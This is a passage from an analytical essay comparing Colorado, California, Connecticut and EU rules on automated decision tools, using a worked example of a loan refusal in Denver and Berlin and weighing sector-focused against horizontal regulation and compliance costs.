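On 15 February 2027, a woman completes an application to a bank for an $8,000 personal loan. A credit agency's software gives her a score of 540, and the bank requires 600. A clerk looks only at the score and confirms the refusal on 1 March.

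Like the ranking software's vendor, the agency had to supply documentation. The bank had to post a notice before using the score, for example on its loan application page. Most banks are exempt from the Privacy Act, so the borrower could not have opted out of profiling. If the Act had applied, the clerk's confirmation would not have been enough to block an opt-out.

The federal credit notice is then normally due by 17 March, counted from the completed application, and Colorado's disclosure is due by 31 March, counted from the decision. One letter can satisfy both laws if the bank sends it by 17 March and includes what Colorado requires.

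Besides adding Colorado's instructions on information, correction and review to the federal notice, the bank should describe the tool's role, in words such as:

> We refused your application because an automated credit score of 540 was below our minimum of 600. An employee confirmed the result but did not review other information.

The August draft would let the bank leave out this description, and federal law lets the bank say in its first letter that she can request the reasons, instead of stating them. If the bank did both, its letter could meet the draft's terms without telling her why it refused her. She should ask for the reasons at once.

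If she requests a human review on 2 April, the bank must confirm the request by 12 April and finish the review by 17 May. The clerk's confirmation does not count as this review, and someone other than the clerk should conduct it whenever feasible. The review may still not help her, because a reviewer who followed the store-card example in the August draft would not look at her payslips.

If the low score reflects someone else's debt, she has to get the agency to fix its record. Under the October draft, the bank would have until 17 April to list who holds the data it does not have. Crenshaw wanted 45 days, which would move that deadline to 17 May, the day the review is due. The agency would then be unlikely to correct its record before the reviewer decided.

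Colorado requires the bank to keep its records until at least 1 March 2030. The federal rules on credit applications require it to keep them for 25 months after the notice, so if it followed only those rules, it could discard them in April 2029, almost a year too early.

If the bank never sends a letter meant to satisfy both laws, the borrower can sue over the missing federal notice, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets applicants claim damages. But only the attorney general can act on the missing Colorado disclosure, for a maximum penalty of $20,000.

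### The borrower in Berlin

If the same facts arose in Berlin, Article 22 of the GDPR would probably cover both the agency's score and the bank's refusal. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the score is an automated decision because the bank draws strongly on it. The refusal is probably solely automated too, since the clerk considered nothing else. The agency and the bank would each need one of the article's exceptions.

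The bank can argue that it needs automation to enter into loan contracts, but this is harder to argue because its clerk could have read the borrower's payslips. The agency's position is even weaker because it has no contract with her. Both companies should have told her about the automated decision.

She cannot simply opt out. She can object to the agency's profiling if her own situation gives her a reason, but the bank may be able to reject an objection by relying on its contract with her.

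If she asks for an explanation after the refusal, the agency might tell her that she would have reached 600 without one recorded debt.

She also has rights under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing, the directive entitles the borrower to an explanation, to give her point of view and to request a review of the decision. The lender must tell her without undue delay that it refused the loan, that the assessment was automated and how she can contest it. The assessment only has to involve automated processing, so these rights also help a borrower whose bank gives the score too little weight for Article 22 to apply. They give the Berlin borrower a procedure much closer to Colorado's than the Berlin job applicant has.

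The AI Act adds almost nothing on 1 March 2027, for the same reasons as in the hiring case. If the agency's system first reached the market in January 2028, the bank, unlike the private employer, would also have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

The data protection authorities can fine the bank and the agency separately, and the borrower can claim compensation from a company whose breach of the GDPR harmed her. National law sets the penalties for breaching the credit directive.

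### The rules side by side

The Colorado column describes the ADMT Act except where it names the Privacy Act. The table leaves out most exemptions and the separate rules on consumer credit.

| Matter | Colorado | EU AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated object | Automated tools used in decisions about people; profiling under the Privacy Act | AI systems, according to their intended use | Processing of personal data |
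| Trigger | The output materially influences a consequential decision | The system is high-risk because of a listed use or product | For Article 22, a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects |
| Duties before sale | No testing or approval; the developer must supply documentation to deployers | Risk management, data checks, technical documents, conformity assessment, CE mark and usually registration | None specific to selling a tool; its user may need an impact assessment |
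| Opt-out | Privacy Act only, and not for job applicants or customers of most banks | None from systems in ordinary use | Article 22 prohibits the decision unless an exception applies; a separate right to object covers some profiling |
| Notice | Before use; a public notice is enough | Deployers must tell people that they are subject to a listed system | When collecting the data, with the logic and consequences of an Article 22 decision |
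| Explanation | Sent without a request within 30 days of an adverse outcome | On request, with no fixed deadline | On request, normally within one month |
| Human review | On request, so far as commercially reasonable | Oversight while the system is in use, but no right to a review afterwards | Human intervention on request when an exception permits an Article 22 decision |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only; up to $20,000 per violation, usually after 60 days to cure until 2030 | National authorities and the AI Office; up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for most high-risk duties | Data protection authorities; up to €20 million or 4% of turnover for Article 22; people can also sue |
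| Start date | Decisions from 1 January 2027; Privacy Act since July 2023 | 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products; most older systems exempt | May 2018 |

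## Sector-focused and horizontal regulation compared

The Denver employer and the Denver bank had much the same duties under the ADMT Act, but the bank also had to follow federal lending law. In Berlin, the borrower could rely on a consumer-credit directive that gave the job applicant no rights. Both places have laws that apply across the economy and laws that apply to a single industry, so the usual contrast between a horizontal EU and a sector-focused America is too simple.

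### How horizontal the two laws are

The EU AI Act applies to every industry, but most of its duties concern only the uses and products on its lists. Those lists were written sector by sector, and they have the kind of gaps that critics usually find in sector law. For example, a tool that predicts property damage by tenants is probably not high-risk under the Act, because it isn't listed. For cars and aircraft, the Act mostly leaves the requirements to existing vehicle and aviation law. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission treated a sectoral, "ad-hoc" approach and a horizontal law for high-risk AI as separate options, but the final Act combines elements of both.

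Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes Colorado's ADMT Act as shifting from regulating "high-risk" AI systems to regulating technology used in consequential decisions. The ADMT Act therefore covers even a points formula written by a person, which the EU AI Act probably does not cover.

The ADMT Act covers seven domains but largely leaves insurance and health care to other laws, and lets schools and lenders use their existing procedures. The Colorado General Assembly also expected the remaining duties to differ by industry. It found that disclosures after an adverse outcome "may vary across consequential decision domains", asked for rules that account for sector-specific practices, and required the attorney general to consult sector regulators while writing them.

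### Colorado's insurance law

Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, a 2021 statute, prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, which might include credit records or shopping habits, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics. The same prohibition applies to algorithms and models that rely on such data.

Discrimination is unfair under the statute if the data or model correlates with a protected characteristic, produces a disproportionately bad result for that group, and the result is worse than the link to insurance losses and costs can reasonably explain. A life insurer could probably defend charging smokers more, even if one ethnic group smokes more than others, but it would have trouble defending a shopping-habits score that raised a group's premiums far more than the group's claims justified.

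Colorado's Division of Insurance writes the detailed rules. Its governance rule has applied to life insurers since November 2023 and to insurers of private cars and health benefit plans since October 2025. Insurers must keep an inventory of their data sources and models, document how they test for unfair discrimination, and make senior management responsible for oversight.

A much more specific draft testing rule from September 2023 would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race and ethnicity from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and premiums. A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approvals, or 5% in premiums, would have triggered further tests to find the variables responsible. For example, an insurer that approved 90% of white applicants and 83% of Black applicants would have had to investigate the seven-point gap if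 it was statistically significant. The division had apparently not adopted this draft when it extended the governance rule in 2025.

Insurers subject to the 2021 statute's requirements must look for discrimination, which the ADMT Act does not require of employers or landlords. But a person they refuse life insurance generally has no right under the ADMT Act to a disclosure or a human review. Senate Bill 26-189 lets the insurance commissioner write rules on notices to customers but does not require any. An insurer not subject to the 2021 statute's requirements must send the ADMT Act's disclosure after an adverse outcome.

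### California's privacy regulations

California put its rules on automated decisions into its general privacy law. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work and health care. They include independent contractors, whom Colorado's employment domain excludes. They do not list insurance or government services, but an insurer must follow them when it screens its own job applicants.

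A late change limited the rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. The agency's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" human decisions, meaning that its output is a key factor. This wording was much closer to Colorado's. The draft would have covered a lender whose loan officer gives heavy weight to a score but also studies the applicant's payslips. The final text does not cover that lender if the officer understands the score and can change the result.

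Californians covered by the rules can opt out of the technology itself, usually through a link in the advance notice. The business cannot make them create an account or pass a formal identity check. It must not start processing if the request arrives beforehand, and must stop within 15 business days if the request arrives later. Colorado's profiling opt-out has no such fixed deadline for stopping.

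The exceptions narrow this considerably. A business can offer a human appeal instead. There is also an exception for tools that solely assess someone's ability to do a job, with similar ones for school admissions and for allocating work and pay. The agency deleted further conditions for these exceptions to simplify compliance, so unless somebody challenges the tool, an employer can largely decide for itself that it works and does not discriminate unlawfully.

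Many businesses will probably choose the human appeal, since it lets them run the software on everyone and reconsider only the cases people contest. A rejected tenant would then be treated much as in Colorado. However, California also requires a risk assessment, and a vendor must give its business customers the facts they need for their own assessments.

### Connecticut's rules for employers

A statute can cover many subjects without being horizontal. Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, *An Act Concerning Online Safety*, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in late May 2026, has separate rules for each subject it covers. It includes provisions on AI companions and employment decisions and sets up a state AI policy office. Holland & Knight (2026) also lists duties for subscription AI services and frontier models.

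The employment rules, as quoted by Mondaq, apply to technology whose output is a substantial factor "used to make or materially influence" an employment decision. Employers must tell workers and applicants about the technology, but they do not have to assess its risks or set up internal governance. The law does not use the term "algorithmic discrimination", which Holland & Knight notes had drawn scrutiny elsewhere. Using such a tool is no defence to a discrimination claim. Ogletree Deakins says the law also protects employees who report AI-related safety concerns.

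The duties cover systems deployed on or after 1 October 2027. If "deployed" means first deployed, an employer that installs a ranking tool in September 2027 could keep using it without giving notice, much as in the EU. As in Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the notice duties. Shipman & Goodwin reports that the attorney general may offer sixty days to correct violations that occur by the end of 2027, so this option covers only the duties' first three months.

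The table compares the scope of the five laws.

| Law | Whom it covers | What triggers the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers and users of AI in all sectors | A listed use or a regulated product |
| Colorado ADMT Act | Organisations of any size, in seven domains | A tool that materially influences a decision |
| California regulations | Businesses above certain thresholds, in five domains | A tool that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision |
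| Connecticut employment rules | Employers | An output that is a substantial factor in an employment decision |
| Colorado SB 21-169 | Insurers | Outside consumer data, or a model that uses it |

### Arguments for one law across sectors

The European Commission argued for a horizontal law when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. It wanted one set of rules for the single market, so that companies would not face a different AI law in each country and people would have the same protection across the EU.

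A general law can also close gaps between industries. FPF points out that the ADMT Act applies to organisations of all sizes and sectors, while privacy laws often exempt smaller companies and government agencies. A landlord, a lender and an employer might all buy scores from the same company. Without a general law, an applicant's right to an explanation would depend on which of them rejected her.

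Whether a system is labeled AI also matters less under a general law. When the California Privacy Protection Agency deleted references to AI from its rules, one commenter feared that companies would call their algorithms AI and claim to be exempt. The agency replied that the rules apply regardless of the technology.

The most convincing argument for horizontal regulation is that it can reach the companies that make the tools. A bank examiner can question a bank about its credit model but may have little power over the software firm that built it. Landlords and most employers have no examiner. A horizontal law can make the developer responsible for documenting or testing a tool once, for every customer. The EU requires both, while Colorado requires developers to describe their tools but not to test them.

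The main objection to horizontal regulation is that a rule general enough to cover every sector is often too vague to follow. The EU AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, which means something different for emergency triage than for a credit score, and a company cannot prove it has met the requirement until someone writes the standard. Colorado's requirement of "commercially reasonable" human review has the same problem. Unless the authorities later add detail for each sector, each company has to guess what these terms require.

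General laws can also impose costs on industries that see little need for them. The California Association of Realtors warned that the audit and risk-assessment requirements in California's package could cost each business tens of thousands of dollars, and that consumers would end up paying. That may be true of some of its members, but it is an objection to the size of the duties, and a housing regulator could have imposed equally expensive ones.

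### Arguments for sector-focused law

A bipartisan U.S. House task force recommended in December 2024 that Congress keep regulating AI by sector, so that agencies could use their existing expertise. The British government took a similar position in a 2023 white paper, which left AI to existing regulators instead of creating a general AI law.

The test in Colorado's insurance statute benefits from sector expertise because it compares a group's treatment with insurance losses and costs, which actuaries already measure. Hiring has no equally good benchmark, because an employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have performed. A single test for both industries would have to leave out the insurance data or require similar data that employers cannot produce.

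Sector law also fits more easily with existing procedures. Federal law already requires a lender to explain a refusal, and a second explanation with different wording could confuse the borrower. Sector law needs fewer exclusions as well, because rules for life insurance do not have to exempt harmless uses such as spell-checkers and spam filters.

But expert regulators can be slow. Four years after Colorado passed the insurance statute, its insurers had a governance rule but apparently no final testing rule. Some decisions also have no regulator with the expertise that sector-focused regulation depends on. Nobody supervises a landlord's screening software the way an insurance commissioner supervises premiums, so enforcement can depend on tenants suing.

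Sector-focused regulation also has trouble with general-purpose tools. If the same model ranks job applicants and prices car insurance, several agencies may each examine one use of it, with none responsible for a fault in the model itself. Even if the agencies cooperated, a vendor could reasonably be unsure which agency's test to follow.

### What compliance costs

The available cost estimates depend heavily on assumptions about scope, so they provide little evidence on whether sector law spares harmless uses.

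According to DataGuidance, a study for the European Commission's 2021 proposal estimated that compliance would cost about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17% of the investment. Those figures imply an investment of about €175,000. For a €2 million investment, the same compliance cost would be 1.5%.

The figure excludes the quality management system, the written procedures that a provider of high-risk AI must have. CEPS (2021), the think tank whose researchers worked on the study, estimated that setting one up from nothing would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, which is about the highest set-up cost plus one year's maintenance. CEPS replied that only a company without such a system would pay the full amount, and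 that later products would cost less.

ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff thought it would be "misleading" to include the cost of quality systems, because most companies that make AI already have them. That assumption seems reasonable for a medical-device maker but not for a three-person start-up selling a hiring tool, so an average that treats them alike is not much use to either.

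Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center for Data Innovation's study, said the debate depended on what share of AI systems would count as high-risk. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, the German politician Voss (2022) challenged the Commission's assumption that the share was only 10%, because he considered the definition expansive. Doubling the share would roughly double the total cost, but the cost per product would stay the same.

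California's estimates changed for the same reason. In July 2024, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) estimated that the ADMT rules would cost $1.43 billion if all 52,326 businesses under the privacy law had to comply, which it called an upper bound. In August, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) estimated that the whole package would cost $3.5 billion in the first year, including about $0.8 billion for the ADMT rules. Most of the total was for cybersecurity audits.

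After narrowing the trigger, the agency assumed in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that 10% of the businesses, or 5,233, would have to follow the ADMT rules. The estimated cost fell to $448 million over ten years, 9% of the package's total. That is about $86,000 per affected business, or $8,600 a year. The agency based the 10% on its "knowledge and expertise", not a survey. If the true share were 30%, the ten-year cost would be about $1.3 billion.

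Economists at CMC (2024), working for the California Chamber of Commerce, called the first-year estimate too low. The estimate included wages and contractor payments but left out how businesses and consumers would respond to the rules. That omission is serious for an opt-out because, although the web form is cheap, a lender may need extra staff to decide applications by hand, or may stop using a good model because too many people refuse it.

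The agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates $282 billion in benefits and $4.8 billion in costs over ten years. All the quantified benefits come from less cybercrime, which the agency attributes to the audits and risk assessments, not to the notices or the opt-out. The agency gives reasons to think transparency has value, but its figures cannot show whether the ADMT rules are worth $448 million.

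None of these estimates compares a horizontal law with a set of sector laws that provide the same protection. A company in one regulated industry might pay less under sector law, while a vendor that sells to five might pay more. The estimates suggest only that a law's trigger can change its total cost severalfold, which is a good reason for legislatures to choose the trigger carefully under either model.

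### When federal agencies change course

Sector law depends on agencies as well as statutes. In January 2025, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) removed its guidance on discrimination and hiring software from its website. In April, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which concern practices that disadvantage a group, even unintentionally. The EEOC later told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules on lending discrimination.

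These changes matter particularly for software, because a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. They do not repeal the statutes. The federal law on job discrimination expressly covers disparate impact, so a rejected applicant can still sue. The lending statute does not expressly mention it, so a borrower depends more on how the agency and the courts interpret that statute. The gap therefore differs by industry.

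The ADMT Act fills little of this gap, because its disclosures do not show how a tool treats different groups. The 2024 Colorado AI Act would have filled more of it by requiring companies to check for disparate impact every year, regardless of federal priorities.

But a horizontal law can also lose its protections in every sector at once. The Colorado legislature removed the duty of care for landlords, lenders and employers with a single bill in 2026. It left the insurance statute in place, so insurers must still guard against unfair discrimination. Sector law was more durable here, but this is one case, and the insurance statute had been in force for years, while the repealed act had not yet taken effect.

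### What Colorado's retreat and the EU's delay show

Both events leave open whether horizontal regulation of AI works. The 2024 Act never took effect, so nobody knows how much discrimination it would have prevented or what compliance would have cost. Its repeal does show that a legislature could not keep enough political support for broad preventive duties, even after passing them.

The replacement law is also horizontal and differs from the original mainly in how much it prescribes in advance. FPF suggests that cautious organisations with large budgets may prefer detailed rules, while start-ups may prefer to accept the risk of litigation. The same choice arises in sector law. Colorado's insurance statute, for example, prescribes quite a lot in advance.

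The EU's delay is more relevant to the choice of regulatory model. Lewis Silkin (2025) explains that the Commission's original proposal tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support tools. This supports the complaint that general requirements are hard to apply without detailed guidance. But a sector law on hiring software would also have needed a way to measure bias, and there is no particular reason to think the standards bodies would have written it faster.

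The EU also kept much more of its law than Colorado did. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the proposal left the Act's risk categories and substantive duties unchanged. It did move slightly towards sector law. Taylor Wessing reports that sectoral conformity procedures would take priority where a system fell under both regimes.

In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), the Commission said that its wider digital package could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers far more than the AI Act, so it does not measure what the delay saves. The Jacques Delors Centre called the package's savings estimates overly simplistic and one-sided, and warned that other effects could outweigh the savings.

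### Whether European law shaped the American laws

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the "Brussels effect". Foreign legislatures may copy the rules, or companies may follow them worldwide because keeping separate versions of a product costs too much.

Two exemptions in the 2024 Colorado AI Act are good evidence of copying from the EU AI Act. The Colorado law exempted systems that perform a narrow procedural task and systems that detect patterns in earlier decisions without replacing a human assessment, and both exemptions closely follow the EU Act's wording. Governor Polis signed the Colorado bill four days before the EU's governments gave their Act final approval, but the European text had been public for months.

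In a February 2025 essay, *The EU AI Act Is Coming to America*, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that state bills on algorithmic discrimination would bring a similar regime to the United States. The bills resembled the EU Act in their risk management and impact assessments, but most of that regime did not take effect. Virginia's governor vetoed one such bill in March 2025, Colorado repealed its version, and Connecticut adopted disclosure duties instead. Colorado's ADMT Act still uses the term "deployer" and still excludes "narrow procedural tasks", but it requires no equivalent of the EU's checks before sale.

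The GDPR's influence has probably lasted longer. The Colorado Privacy Act's opt-out applies to decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects", almost the same words as Article 22 of the GDPR. FPF notes that Colorado's 2024 AI Act borrowed related wording from the Privacy Act, and that the governor's office moved away from that framework when it drafted the AI Act's replacement.

California's rules resemble the ADMT Act and its rules more closely than the EU AI Act does. Both states exclude the same fourteen technologies, from calculators to web hosting, but Colorado's 2024 Act already had a similar list, so it is hard to tell which state copied the other. The Colorado attorney general's August draft more clearly follows California. Its definition of financial services matches California's earlier one, as does its suggestion that a company could tell people the five most common outputs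 of its tool.

Companies have had little reason to apply the EU's high-risk rules worldwide because those rules have not yet taken effect. That could change after December 2027. A vendor that wants to sell a new hiring tool in Berlin will then have to examine its data for bias, and may learn that the tool works poorly for older applicants. If it sells the same version in Denver, Colorado law requires it to disclose that known limitation to the employer.
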